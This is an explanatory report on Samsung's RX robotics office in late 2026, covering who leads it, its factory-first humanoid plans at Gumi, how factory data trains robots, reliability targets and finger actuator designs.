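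Hyundai has also published its targets. It wants the capacity to build 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028, and plans to put at least 25,000 into its group's plants over time. At full capacity, it would build 25,000 robots in ten months, so it will probably need outside customers fairly soon. That may be why it is working on a service that combines robots with maintenance and software updates.

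Atlas is due to start work in Georgia in 2028, arranging parts in the order workers need them, and to move on to assembly from 2030. 최 warned that Hyundai still had to cut costs and prove that the robot was durable, reliable and safe around people. Samsung named 2030 as the date for converting its factories, but had not published comparable figures for how many humanoids it would build or a date for the first to start regular work.

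## Who leads the RX office

Roh Tae-moon heads the RX office himself. Some English-language coverage named Lee Dong-kun as the head of the office, but Samsung appointed Lee to run its Robotics Strategy Team.

### How Lee came to be called the head

The best evidence that Roh leads the RX office is Samsung's notice of its senior appointments on 20 November 2026, *삼성전자 사장단 인사*. It includes RX사업추진실장, head of the RX office, among Roh's titles both before and after the reshuffle. The last syllable, *jang* (장), is the usual Korean suffix for the person in charge of a unit.

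Korean reporters had described the arrangement correctly since July. On the day of the announcement, 진 (2026) wrote in *삼성전자, 'RX사업추진실' 신설…노태문 대표가 직접 지휘* that Roh would command the office directly. Two days later, 권 reported that Roh held the post alongside his other jobs. Financial News also reported, in English, that Roh would lead the office and Lee the strategy team.

Shaik, by contrast, wrote that Lee would head "Samsung RX" while Roh oversaw it personally. Shaik identified Lee as head of the Robotics Strategy Team in the same sentence, and so seems to have treated the two jobs as one.

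The English word "oversee" probably caused much of the confusion about who leads the division. Quartz wrote that Roh would oversee the division directly, which is accurate but sounds as if somebody else runs it from day to day. Engadget's *Samsung establishes a robotics division* likewise had Roh overseeing the division and Lee heading its strategy. A reader looking for the head would naturally pick Lee, the only person described as heading anything. It is also unusual for a chief executive to head a unit that reports to the chief executive.

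| Person | Role in the RX office | Background | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roh Tae-moon | Head of the office | Samsung's phone business | In post since July |
| Lee Dong-kun | Head of the Robotics Strategy Team | Hyundai Motor Group | In post since July |
| Kris Hauser | Head of the robotics lab | University of Illinois | In post by September |
| Hyung Seung-yong | Head of the Robotics System Group | Robot drive units and control | Promoted in November |
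| Koo Dong-han | Head of the Physical AI Lab | Hyundai Motor, then Samsung Research | Promoted in November |
| Kim Hyoun-jin | Not announced | Seoul National University | Due to join; no public confirmation |
| Kim Ui-kyum | Not announced | Ajou University | Due to join; no public confirmation |

### Roh Tae-moon

Roh made his career in phones. Samsung's *Appointment of New Chief Executive Officer* (2025) lists his main posts since 2011, none of them in robotics. He ran teams developing new mobile products, then managed phone strategy, and from 2017 led the main mobile research and development office. In January 2020 he took over the whole phone business. He also headed Samsung's design centre from 2022 to 2025.

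Roh became an executive early, at 38, according to Oh Il-sun, who heads the Korea CXO Institute, a research firm that tracks executives.

His record in phones is good on sales but recently poor on profit. Samsung sold a little over 20 million Galaxy S20 phones in 2020, the year he took over, while recent S series have reportedly sold more than 45 million each in their launch years (권 and 박, 2026, *MX 지휘봉 넘긴 노태문 "여러분과 함께한 것은 영광이자 자랑"*). But memory chips became much more expensive towards the end of his time in charge, and in the third quarter of 2026 the phone and network businesses together lost 600 billion won on sales of 37.7 trillion won.

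That experience is useful for turning a prototype into a product, the part of the RX office's job that Samsung has found hardest. A phone chief has to set a price early, choose suppliers and build millions of small, precise mechanisms that survive daily use. Roh has less knowledge of robots than Oh Jun-ho brought to the Future Robotics Office, so he depends more on the specialists below him.

### Lee Dong-kun and Boston Dynamics

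Lee joined Samsung in May 2026 as an executive vice president, according to Engadget. About two months later, Samsung asked him to write its long-term robot road map. Several reports call him a "vice president", a literal translation of his Korean rank, *busajang* (부사장), but Samsung usually uses "vice president" in English for the rank below, *sangmu* (상무).

Before that, he worked on robot strategy at Hyundai Motor Group, which owns Boston Dynamics. 박 described his role most precisely, saying he was in charge of Boston Dynamics' operating strategy, among other things, while at Hyundai.

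Other versions make the link sound closer. Lee Gyu-lee of The Korea Times wrote that he had led robotics strategy "at Hyundai Motor Group and Boston Dynamics", which could mean that he worked for both. According to GDN Online, his work at Hyundai included "the direction of Boston Dynamics", which could be misread to mean that he ran the company. The article by 고 described him as a Boston Dynamics alumnus in the headline but placed his work at Hyundai in the text. There is no good evidence that he held a job at Boston Dynamics or designed any of its robots.

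Lee's experience may suit Samsung better than an engineering job would have. Hyundai bought a famous robot laboratory with few commercial products and had to work out how to use its machines in car plants. Samsung has a similar problem with Rainbow Robotics, and Lee has seen such a relationship from the parent company's side. How much of Hyundai's robot plan was his own work isn't public.

### Kim Hyoun-jin and Kim Ui-kyum

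Samsung named two professors in its July announcement. Kim Hyoun-jin of Seoul National University works on autonomous robots and their control. Kim Ui-kyum of Ajou University works on robot hands and manipulation, and has designed a robot hand.

Kim Hyoun-jin, who publishes as H. Jin Kim, helped achieve an early success in reinforcement learning on a real machine. *Autonomous helicopter flight via reinforcement learning* (2003) describes how Ng, Kim and colleagues taught an unmanned Yamaha helicopter to hover. A helicopter is hard to control because it is unstable, and a change in one control disturbs movement in several directions. Letting a program learn by trial and error in the air would have risked crashing the helicopter.

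The team therefore began by recording a human pilot's commands and the helicopter's movements. They used 339 seconds of flight to build a statistical model of how the helicopter responded, and kept another 140 seconds to check the model's predictions. The program then used the model to score each controller on 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds, with higher scores for staying near the target without jerky commands, and kept adjusting the controller to raise the score. On the real helicopter, the finished controller hovered more steadily than a trained human pilot. The team went on to fly manoeuvres from a model helicopter competition.

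Engineers now train walking humanoids in a broadly similar way, but with far more computing power. The robot first practices in simulation, where it falls thousands of times, so that it falls less often in the laboratory. In both cases, a controller can learn to exploit errors in the simulation and then fail on the real machine. This problem is worse for robot hands, because friction and the exact point of contact are hard to simulate.

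It isn't clear whether either professor has started work at Samsung. In July, Lee Gyu-lee wrote that they "will join", and Financial News wrote that they were "expected to join". Neither Samsung nor the two universities seem to have confirmed since then that either has started.

The terms aren't public either, and they matter because a professor on full-time leave can run a laboratory and manage its engineers, while one who keeps a university job may come in a day or two a week as an adviser. In that case, the university may also have a claim on some of the inventions. Samsung gave Lee a specific team to run but announced only the professors' fields, so their roles may still have been under discussion in July.

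### Kris Hauser

Kris Hauser, an American computer scientist, heads the RX office's robotics lab. The Chinese news site ifeng described him as the lab's head when it quoted his September remark about factory reliability in *三星杀入人形机器人赛道，首款产品拟于明年CES亮相* (2026), its 30 November account of the Reuters story.

Hauser had spent most of his career at universities. According to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign's *Kris Hauser*, he received his doctorate from Stanford in 2008, joined Indiana University in 2009, where he founded the Intelligent Motion Lab, and moved to Duke in 2014. He also consulted for Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, from 2019 to 2023. The university's page lists him as a professor at Illinois, but he may be on leave or hold both jobs, or the page may be out of date.

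Samsung has not published the date Hauser joined. Accounts of the July announcement name Lee and the two professors but not Hauser, and by September he was speaking as head of the lab. He may have joined between those dates, or he may already have been at Samsung in July without the company mentioning him.

Hauser's Stanford thesis, listed on his CV as *Motion Planning for Legged and Humanoid Robots*, deals with a problem that walking and manipulation share. A robot crossing rough ground has to choose where to put each foot and how to move every joint between footholds. One of his test cases was ATHLETE, a NASA vehicle designed for the moon, with six legs and six joints in each leg. A computer can't search through every possible movement of 36 joints, and most of those movements would tip the vehicle over.

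Hauser's planner first picked a promising sequence of contacts, such as "lift leg three and put it on that rock". For each step, it then searched, partly at random, for a joint movement that kept the robot balanced, within its joint limits and clear of collisions. Such a search can find a movement if one exists but normally can't prove that none does, so a single impossible step could waste a lot of time. The planner therefore estimated which steps were likely to work, tried those first, and returned to the doubtful ones only if necessary. Hauser applied the same approach to HRP-2, a Japanese humanoid.

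This relates fairly directly to Samsung's factory work. When a robot hand turns a circuit board, its fingers let go and take hold again in a certain order, much as feet do on rocks. The software has to choose the contacts and then find finger movements that never leave the board unsupported. Many laboratories now train neural networks to do this instead of planning it explicitly, but Hauser's background could still help check whether a movement is safe or find out why it failed.

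### The promotions of 24 November 2026

Samsung promoted two of the RX office's unit heads in its annual round. Both became *sangmu*, the first rung of the executive ranks.

- **Hyung Seung-yong** (형승용), head of the Robotics System Group, for improving the design and control of robot drive units. 박 reported that this work had laid a basis for commercialising both factory robots and humanoids.
- **Koo Dong-han** (구동한), head of the Physical AI Lab, for humanoid walking and whole-body control, and for robot AI based on reinforcement learning.

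A third promotion was less directly related to robots. Mathieu Apotheker leads the DX Division's Corporate Development Group, which is outside the RX office. He became an executive vice president for helping to negotiate acquisitions and investments in AI and robotics, according to 박 (2026), *삼성전자 임원 승진 19% 감소…HBM·로봇·AI 인재 전진 배치*. He is likely to be involved if Samsung buys or invests in more robot companies.

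The promotions are a modest sign of the RX office's standing. Samsung promoted 131 people, 30 fewer than the year before despite record profits, and 61 of them were in the DX Division. Only two of those 61 new executives are in the RX office, though the office is probably also a small part of the division. The type of work Samsung rewarded is more informative. The reported robotics promotions were for work on motors, walking and balance, and none was for sales or product planning.

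### Should a chief executive run it himself?

Samsung argues that direct control will help it move faster. In the July statement that Lee Gyu-lee quoted, the company promised "swift decision-making and execution" and a nimble response to the market. 이 interpreted the move the same way. 고 explained it more fully, saying that a robot combines AI, chips, sensors, software and manufacturing, and citing long-standing criticism that separating development from business slows a company down.

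Access to factories is a stronger argument, because Samsung wants to use its robots there first. If the RX office wanted to stop a phone line for two days to test a humanoid, the plant manager, whose job is to produce phones, would have good reason to refuse. As head of the DX Division, Roh can tell the manager to accept the lost output. He has said that Samsung's range of plants, from chips to appliances, gives it an advantage in collecting process data, Financial News reported. But the chip plants belong to Jun Young-hyun's division, so Roh would need to persuade Jun, his equal, to give the RX office access to them.

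The same limit applies to money, since most of Samsung's profit comes from chips and Roh can't simply spend the chip division's cash. The Business Support Office under Park Hark-kyu also has a say in strategy and investment. People inside the company expect stricter reviews of weak businesses in 2027, 박 reported. A robot unit with no known sales would be easy to cut, but having a chief executive as its head should protect it.

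The main concern about the arrangement is whether Roh has enough time. From July to 20 November he was co-CEO and head of the DX Division, the phone business and the RX office. The phone business alone could have taken all his working time, as it was launching new folding phones and heading for a quarterly loss. Named public critics of his combined roles are hard to find, but Samsung's decision in November gives the concern some support. It handed the phone business to its chief operating officer, Choi Won-joon, a former Qualcomm engineer, so that Roh could concentrate on newer work such as robots.

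Samsung did not say that Roh had been overstretched. Jun gave up the memory business on the same day, and 박 described a general division of labour in which business heads are responsible for current products and the two chief executives for longer-term growth. The change may therefore have had little to do with robots in particular, but it removed the most obvious objection to Roh leading the RX office.

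As head of DX, he is still responsible for televisions, appliances, network equipment and phones, and in his farewell message he promised the phone staff that he would keep helping with their problems. Samsung has not announced a deputy who could run the RX office in his absence. Lee may do some of this in practice, in which case the English reports were wrong about his title but closer to the truth about his daily work. There is no direct evidence of that, and a strategy chief is not obviously the right person to settle a dispute between the hand researchers and the actuator engineers.

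Because Roh runs the RX office directly, its standing also depends on him. Han Jong-hee's death in 2025 had already left it unclear who supervised the Future Robotics Office. If Roh left, the RX office would need a new head and a new sponsor at the same time.

The arrangement seems sensible while the office is mainly trying to get robots into Samsung's own plants, because Roh's authority over the phone and appliance factories helps more there than a full-time manager's attention would. That advantage will shrink once the office has outside customers, who will expect someone to be responsible for deliveries and repairs every day.

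## Factories first: the Gumi site, robot data and the 2030 plan

Samsung plans to use its robots in its own plants first, then sell them to other companies, and eventually to households. Roh described this sequence in January 2026, and the RX office was expected to turn it into a concrete business plan. So far only the factory stage has dates.

박 reported that Samsung intends to start with production lines that have little automation. The humanoids would collect data on the work there, which Samsung would use to improve its industrial robots. People on such lines generally still do the jobs that ordinary machines do badly, like plugging in a flexible cable. Samsung would therefore get data on the tasks it most needs to learn about, but its robots would have to start with hard ones.

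Accounts of the later stages are vaguer. 이 of the Segye Ilbo, a different reporter, put robots for industry and businesses before consumer robots. Quartz wrote that humanoids would eventually reach "homes and retail settings", without saying which would come first. According to ifeng, Samsung eventually wants robots that do housework and help older people. But Vargas (2026), in *Samsung’s humanoid robot ambitions are real, but factories come first*, noted that the consumer models have no launch timeline.

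Samsung has wanted robots for delicate factory work for at least a decade. According to Siegel's *Samsung is developing robots to replace cheap Chinese labour* (2015), the South Korean government gave the company a multi-million dollar investment that year to develop machines for jobs that normally need nimble human fingers. Eleven years later, Samsung still has lines with little automation, so that project can't have solved the problem.

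### What Samsung promised for 2030

On 1 March 2026, just before the MWC trade show in Barcelona, Samsung announced a strategy to turn all its manufacturing operations into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. It said it was gradually introducing humanoid and task-specific robots across its production lines, and named four types of robot.

| Samsung's name | Job |
|---|---|
| Operating Robots | Running production lines and managing facilities |
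| Logistics Robots | Handling materials and moving them around |
| Assembly Robots | Precise manufacturing tasks |
| Environmental Safety Robots | Watching for hazards in places that are dangerous or hard for people to reach |

Samsung didn't say which of these would be humanoids. A logistics robot would probably be a cart. The RX office's prototype, which is designed for precise work with its hands, fits best under assembly.

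The 2030 deadline applies to the factories, not to humanoids in particular. Much of the strategy is software, including digital twins of the production process and AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision). Samsung wants agents to handle quality control, production, logistics and predictive maintenance (repairing machines before they break). The announcement sets no criteria for an "AI-driven" factory and gives no number of robots. A plant with excellent scheduling software and a few dozen transport robots might qualify, so Samsung could meet its target with very few humanoids.

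The plan also predates the RX office by almost five months. In July, 이 wrote that the new office would speed up the move to robot-based autonomous factories by 2030, which emphasizes robots more than Samsung's wording did in March.

Samsung plans to test its humanoid in its own phone and television plants in the second half of 2027, according to 조 of the Korean news site Newspim. That would leave two to three and a half years between the first trials and the 2030 deadline for its factories, depending on when the trials start and whether "by 2030" includes 2030 itself. This is a short time for a new kind of machine, and another reason to expect Samsung to rely mainly on software and simpler robots to meet the deadline.

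### Robots for the chip plants

"All manufacturing operations" includes the chip plants, but the RX office doesn't seem to be in charge of robots there. A separate team was publicly known by September, when the site SamMobile published Farooqui's *Samsung has a team working on robots for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026). On 26 November the Electronic Times identified it as the DS Division's Robotics Team, under the organisation that manages the division's manufacturing and infrastructure. Lee Seok-won, an executive vice president, heads the team.

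The newspaper attributed its report to "the industry" but said it had confirmed that the team was already working. The team reportedly plans to choose outside robot companies as partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into the plants from 2028. Several Korean robot makers were preparing to apply. Rainbow Robotics could win orders under the plan, but the plan could equally bring its competitors into Samsung's most profitable factories.

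Chip plants already move wafers, the thin discs on which chips are made, largely by machine. People still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings, and the team wants to reduce this work. These jobs are hard to teach to a robot that learns from examples. A worker on a phone line who fits a cable every 30 seconds does it 960 times in an eight-hour shift, but a technician might replace a particular valve only a few times a year. A large plant has many identical machines, which would provide more examples, but collecting enough would still take much longer than on a phone line.

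### What is planned and what exists at Gumi

Samsung makes smartphones in Gumi, a city in North Gyeongsang Province in south-eastern South Korea. Samsung Electronics and its IT services affiliate, Samsung SDS, plan four facilities there that are easy to confuse.

| Facility | Purpose | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data Factory | Collecting data from industrial work | Announced by Samsung in July; reportedly being set up |
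| Pilot line | Small-scale manufacturing or testing | Reportedly being set up |
| Humanoid production line | Mass production of robots | Planned, with no public start date |
| AI data centre (Samsung SDS) | Computing power for AI | Reportedly under construction; due to open in 2029 |

According to Lee's report on the July announcement, the Data Factory will collect and analyse data from real industrial settings so that Samsung can deploy robots quickly. Samsung called its data capabilities a key competitive advantage. It doesn't seem to have said how large the facility will be, how many robots or people will work there, or when it will open.

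Even less is known about the pilot line. *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* (Kim, 2026), a machine-translated article, describes Samsung as establishing "a data factory and manufacturing pilot line in Gumi". This could be a small line where Samsung would learn how to make humanoids by building its first robots, or a copy of a phone line where robots would practise and Samsung would learn how to use them.

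The humanoid production line has the best documentary evidence. It appears in Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a notice to investors dated 29 June. The notice covers domestic investment of about 2,450 trillion won from 2026 to 2040. About 2,100 trillion of that is for semiconductors, which leaves about 350 trillion for everything else, including the robot line. (The 2,655 trillion won that Financial News reported for the June plan probably includes other companies in the group.) Samsung gave no separate cost or completion date for the line, warned that the whole plan could change, and left the board resolution date blank.

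On 3 July, Roh told a government briefing in the southern city of Jinju that Samsung companies would invest about 60 trillion won in Yeongnam, the south-east of the country, including 19 trillion won in Gumi (Kong, 2026, *Samsung’s Noh Tae-moon*). The Gumi investment is about $13 billion at the exchange rate Quartz used. The other 41 trillion won is for batteries, electronic components and ships.

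The 19 trillion won covers both the humanoid lines and the SDS data centre, and neither company has published how much is for each. AI data centres are very expensive, so the robots could easily be the smaller part. But even a tenth of the total, 1.9 trillion won, would be more than five times what Samsung spent on its Rainbow shares.

The period of the Gumi investment is also unclear. According to Busan Metropolitan City's (2026) record of the same briefing, Samsung Electro-Mechanics plans to invest 15 trillion won in its Busan plant until 2040. If the Gumi investment is spread over a similar period, it would average a little over 1.3 trillion won a year.

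Politics is another reason to treat these totals with some caution. Samsung released its June plan on the day of a national briefing at the presidential office, and President Lee Jae-myung presided over the Jinju event. According to Caixin Global's *South Korea Bets on Chips and AI in Sweeping Industrial Push* (2026), his industrial strategy rests on chips, physical AI and AI data centres, which take in factory data and return the results to manufacturing and robotics. The plans for Gumi match that strategy almost exactly. At Jinju, Roh also asked the government for incentives and a special industrial complex for robotics, and a large investment figure supports such a request.

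Construction seems to have begun only on the data centre. The Newspim article *로봇 생산은 구미, 연산·관제는 SDS…삼성 휴머노이드 사업 밑그림* (이, 2026) reports that it had started by 3 November. SDS plans to test robots at affiliates' sites, release a platform for controlling robot fleets in 2027, and open the data centre in 2029. Until then, Samsung will have to train its robots on computers elsewhere. The humanoid line was still at the planning stage on 31 October, when the news agency Newsis described Samsung as working towards a production base in Gumi.

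### How factory data trains a robot

Samsung hasn't published its training method in detail. The usual cycle has five steps, and the job of plugging a display cable into a phone's circuit board can illustrate them.

The cycle begins with recording. A worker can do the job in front of cameras, perhaps wearing gloves that measure finger positions. This is fast and hardly disturbs production, but a robot's hand has different proportions and joints, so software has to adapt each movement to the robot, as it did when KIST's researchers taught Mahru II to dance. Alternatively, a person can steer the robot by remote control, which is called teleoperation. This is slower and needs a robot for every operator, but it records the commands sent to the robot's motors along with its camera images and sensor data. At 30 readings a second, one ten-second insertion produces 300 examples of what to do in a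 particular situation.

Engineers then use these examples to train a control model, typically a neural network, through imitation learning. Each example pairs an observation *o* (the images, joint angles and forces at one moment) with the action *a* that the demonstrator took. The model outputs an action, π(*o*), and training adjusts the model to minimise the average squared error, ‖π(*o*) − *a*‖². The main weakness of this method is that small errors build up. If the plug drifts a millimetre to the left, the camera image may look unlike anything in the recordings, and the next movement is likely to be worse.

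Simulation helps with this because the robot can practise recovering from its mistakes. Engineers run many virtual copies of the bench at once and vary the cable's position and stiffness, the friction of the fingertips and the lighting. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward when the plug goes in and gradually becomes more likely to repeat the movements that led to it. A simulated cable never bends exactly like a real one, so a model that does well in simulation still needs to be tested on a real bench.

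The robot then goes to a test bench and later to a working line, with somebody nearby to take over. Engineers measure how often it succeeds and how long it takes, since a robot that always succeeds but needs twice the allotted time would hold up the whole line.

The last step is to learn from failures. When the plug misses, the system saves the seconds before the miss, and an operator guides the robot through the correction. Engineers add both to the training data, retrain the model and check that it can still do everything it could before. A factory helps because rare problems, such as a slightly warped tray, eventually turn up if the robot repeats the job often enough.

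| Step | What Samsung has confirmed | What rests on press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Recording work | It will collect data from industrial sites at the Data Factory | The robot learns by imitating human movements |
| Training a control model | It plans to use the Data Factory's data to improve robot intelligence, and has promoted an executive for reinforcement learning work | Imitation and virtual practice work together |
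| Practising in simulation | It will use digital twins of its manufacturing processes, though not specifically for robot training | The robot trains repeatedly in virtual environments |
| Testing on the line | Its own factories come first | Humanoid trials in phone and television plants in the second half of 2027 |
| Feeding failures back | The Data Factory will work closely with the Seoul researchers | Repeated training on real process data |

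The reports about imitation and virtual practice come from Kim, whose article relies at least partly on unnamed industry sources. They are believable because many other robot developers combine the two methods. 이 called repeated training on data from real production essential to the 2030 plan, and 고 expected Samsung to test and improve the robots in the group's plants. But neither described a working feedback loop, and Samsung hasn't confirmed whether it records workers, teleoperated robots or both.

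### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Kris Hauser said in September that factories want 99.99 per cent success instead of 99, which means cutting the failure rate by a factor of a hundred.

A robot that does one task every 30 seconds around the clock does 2,880 tasks a day. At a 99 per cent success rate it fails about 29 times a day, and at 99.99 per cent about once every three to four days.

| Success rate | Failures a day | Average time between failures |
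|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28.8 | 50 minutes |
| 99.5% | 14.4 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.98% | 0.58 | about 42 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.29 | about 3.5 days |

If a worker needs five minutes to clear each failure, the 99 per cent robot is out of action for 144 minutes a day, a tenth of its working time. The 99.99 per cent robot loses less than a minute and a half. The difference grows when robots work one after another. On a line of 20 robots that are each 99 per cent reliable, at least one robot would fail on about 18 per cent of phones. If each were 99.99 per cent reliable, that would fall to about 0.2 per cent.

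Formic, a company unrelated to Samsung that supplies robots to factories, uses almost the same standard as Samsung's Hauser. Its minimum success rate is 99.98 per cent, according to *Formic’s 99.98% Rule*. That means two failures a day at 10,000 operations, which the company considers few enough for a factory to work around. Formic reaches that rate by choosing well-tested parts over the newest ones. Samsung is attempting something much harder, because its hand, body and control software are all new.

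Sanctuary AI, which develops general-purpose robots, reported a success rate of at least 99.5 per cent on a wire-plugging task at a major car parts supplier, with each cycle taking 2.54 seconds. That is impressively fast for a job much like Samsung's cable task. But at exactly 99.5 per cent, the robot would fail about once every eight and a half minutes, a failure rate fifty times the one Hauser said factories want.

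One way to close the gap is to let the robot try again. If it succeeds 99 per cent of the time on each attempt, notices every miss and has time for a second attempt, it fails only when both attempts fail. That happens one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), giving a success rate of 99.99 per cent. But this assumes that the two attempts are independent and that the first does no damage. A badly bent cable may cause both attempts to fail, and if the first attempt cracks a circuit board, a second can't succeed. A robot that can tell when it has failed, and does no damage when it fails, may therefore be more valuable than one with a slightly better first attempt.

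Proving such reliability also takes a long time. As a rule of thumb, if a robot does a task *n* times without failing, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To establish 99 per cent reliability, Samsung would need 300 successes in a row, which takes two and a half hours at one task every 30 seconds. To establish 99.99 per cent, it would need 30,000 in a row, which takes more than ten days. Samsung could test this on a pilot line, but not in a trade-show demonstration. It would in principle have to restart the count after any major software change.

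### How much is Samsung's factory data worth?

Samsung's factories could give it an advantage over robot companies that have to persuade customers to let them in. 조 wrote in September that these sites were becoming a main weapon in the humanoid race, along with Samsung SDS's experience of introducing robots. (SDS calls this work Robotics Transformation and shortens it to RX as well, a third meaning of the abbreviation.)

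The advantage is limited because most of the data a factory already has isn't the kind a robot needs. Inspection images and machine logs can show that a cable was loose, but not how a worker's fingers moved or how hard they pressed. Samsung will have to record that from scratch, which is presumably why it needs a Data Factory. Its rivals can do the same. Hyundai has car plants, and LG is building its own data factory.

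A more serious doubt is whether data from one task helps with another. Design World (2025) reported that Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has written about a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and chatbots. A person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have nothing comparable to learn from. If Samsung recorded 1,000 workstations for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, it would collect about 550 years of experience annually. At that rate, it would take around 180 years to collect 100,000 years of experience.

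That comparison is crude, and it matters much less for a factory robot than for a household one, because a machine that only plugs in cables doesn't need to know how to fold shirts. Simulation can also supply some of the missing practice, and robot learning has probably improved since Goldberg made his estimate.

Some of what a robot learns on one factory task seems likely to transfer to another. Next year's phone will have a different cable in a different place, but the hand, the lighting and the feel of a plug clicking into its socket will be much the same. A robot that has learned to work on one phone model may need only a little new data for the next. Transfer from the phone line to the appliance plant is less certain, because the parts are bigger and heavier and the movements use more of the body.

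Transfer from factories to homes is the most doubtful, and Samsung's plan to enter factories before homes partly depends on it. Circuit boards on a line are nearly identical and arrive in trays, while kitchens all differ and contain things like wet glasses, soft fruit and a child's toy on the floor. Samsung could still learn from its factory years how to build durable actuators and hands cheaply, but its robots will probably learn much less about household tasks such as clearing a table.

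Samsung could test the claim by publishing how many demonstrations its robot needs for each new task, but it hasn't done so. If the first cable took 1,000 demonstrations and the tenth took 50, the data would clearly be generalizing to new tasks. If the tenth still took 900, Samsung would have a collection of separate skills, each needing its own large set of demonstrations.

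## The humanoid robot, from the August demonstration to the plans for CES 2027

On 22 July, the morning after Samsung announced the RX office, 박 reported that the company was working towards showing a demonstration model of a humanoid at CES. Over the next four months the office showed its work privately to executives, Samsung's chairman and board members. In early December the public still hadn't seen the robot, and Samsung doesn't seem to have released a picture of it. News sites often illustrated their stories with Rainbow's robots instead, but these don't indicate what the prototype looks like.

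### The private demonstrations

| Date | Who came | What the robot reportedly did |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on 10 August | Roh Tae-moon and other executives | Made various movements and took photographs with a camera |
| 27 October | Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong | No details public |
| 26 November | Five board members, Roh and the chief technology officer | Whole-body control; picking up and handling objects |

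The August event was the office's first demonstration for executives, according to mt.co.kr. Its exact date isn't public, but it must have taken place in the three weeks after 21 July. Roh came to check the technology and discuss the direction of the business.

Taking a photograph is a good test for a robot hand because some fingers have to hold the camera steady while another pushes against it to press the button. If the button needs two newtons of force (about the weight of a 200-gram phone), the other fingers have to push back with two newtons at the same moment, or the camera tilts. The number of attempts the robot needed isn't known.

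Lee Jae-yong visited on the fourth anniversary of his becoming chairman. 박 (2026), in *삼성·LG 휴머노이드 CES 출격…'일하는 로봇' 경쟁 본격화*, reported that he had watched a demonstration and was said to be pleased with the robot. This second-hand account of his reaction is weak evidence about the robot itself.

The board's review took place at the Seoul R&D Campus and lasted about 90 minutes. Roh and the chief technology officer, Yoon Janghyun, attended with five board members, whom iNews24 named as Shin Je-yoon (the chairman), Cho Hye-kyung, Lee Hyuk-jae, Heo Eun-nyeong and Kim Jun-sung. Jun Young-hyun, the co-CEO who runs the chip division, is not on the list, but it ends with the Korean for "and others", so he may have attended.

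Cho, a professor of applied AI at Hansung University and a former president of the Korea Robotics Society, was the best qualified to judge the robot. She reportedly asked at each stage what made Samsung's technology different, but the answers aren't public. The review was one of the few occasions when someone above Roh could question the office's work. Samsung reportedly settled on the CES debut afterward.

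iNews24 and Kim Ahyoung of MoneyToday each published a detailed Korean account of the review on the morning of 29 November. The two accounts name the same seven people in the same order and share most of the technical details, so they probably come from the same briefing. Both attribute their information to "the industry". Reuters published its own story that day, citing one unnamed person, and Samsung declined to comment (Faisal, 2026, *Samsung Shows Its First Humanoid Robot to the Board*).

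Neither Korean account mentions walking. Whole-body control suggests legs, because a two-legged robot has to keep its balance whenever its arms move, but a wheeled robot with a bending waist needs similar control. Samsung promoted Koo Dong-han partly for work on humanoid walking, so at least one of its prototypes probably has legs.

### Two robots, and the names HE and HR

Reuters' source described one prototype, but on 1 December 박 reported that Samsung would show two robots of its own at CES. Three days later the Yonhap story in The Korea Herald described them as a fairly compact robot for complex tasks and a human-sized one that can exert more force. An anonymous company official told Yonhap that Samsung "could potentially unveil both robots". That is less definite than 박's version and, a month before the show, probably closer to the truth. Free Press Journal's *Beyond Smartphones & Appliances!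 Samsung & LG Eye Humanoid Robot Debuts* (2026) repeats the Yonhap story without adding independent evidence for the two models.

The names HE and HR have much weaker support. Their earliest public use seems to be on 30 November, when Matei (2026) wrote in *Samsung may unveil its HE and HR next-gen robots at CES 2027*, on the site SamMobile, that the two robots might appear under those names. Matei's source for them is unclear. The article also says that Lee Dong-kun leads the RX office under Roh's supervision, a mistake that had been circulating since July. On 1 December, 박 reported that Samsung had not yet decided on a name for its humanoid.

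Both could be right if HE and HR are internal project codes, which companies often drop before a launch. There seems to be no public information on what the letters stand for or which code belongs to the compact robot. It is also unclear whether the board saw one robot or both.

### How the hand might work

The August and November reports describe different ways of moving the robot's fingers. In August, mt.co.kr wrote that Samsung was understood to be developing a tendon mechanism. In November, Kim and iNews24 both described actuators connected directly to each finger joint. Kim Ui-kyum, the Ajou University professor whom Samsung recruited, has published a design for a hand that uses a third method, linkages.

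All three have to produce enough torque at the finger joints. Suppose a fingertip must press a plug into its socket with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. If the fingertip is 8 cm from the knuckle, the knuckle needs a torque of 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 newton metres (N·m). That is little for a shoulder motor but a lot for anything small enough to fit inside a finger.

In a tendon-driven finger, a motor in the forearm or palm winds in a cable that runs along the finger and is fixed beyond the joint. The torque on the joint is the cable's tension multiplied by the cable's distance from the joint's centre. At 1 cm, the plug needs a tension of 80 newtons. A cable can only pull, so a spring or a second cable has to straighten the finger.

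The big advantage is that the fingers can be slim and light. The main cost is friction wherever the cable bends round a guide. Engineers estimate it with

*T*<sub>finger</sub> = *T*<sub>motor</sub> · e<sup>−μθ</sup>

where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the total angle of the bends in radians. With μ = 0.1 and bends adding up to 180 degrees, only 73 per cent of the pull reaches the finger, so the motor has to pull with about 110 newtons to deliver 80. The loss also changes as the finger and wrist move. A controller that judges the grip from the motor's effort alone will therefore often be wrong, and may need force sensors in the fingertips. Cables stretch and wear as well.

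With **actuators at the joints**, each joint has its own small motor and gears. A motor that produces 0.01 N·m, driving 100-to-1 gears that are 80 per cent efficient, gives the required 0.8 N·m. No cable crosses the wrist, and a sensor at the joint can measure its angle directly.

The drawback of the gears is that the finger doesn't give way easily when it hits something. The inertia of the motor's rotor, as felt at the fingertip, grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies it by 10,000. An unexpected knock may therefore damage the gears or the object. A lower ratio makes the finger gentler and faster but needs a stronger, usually bigger motor.

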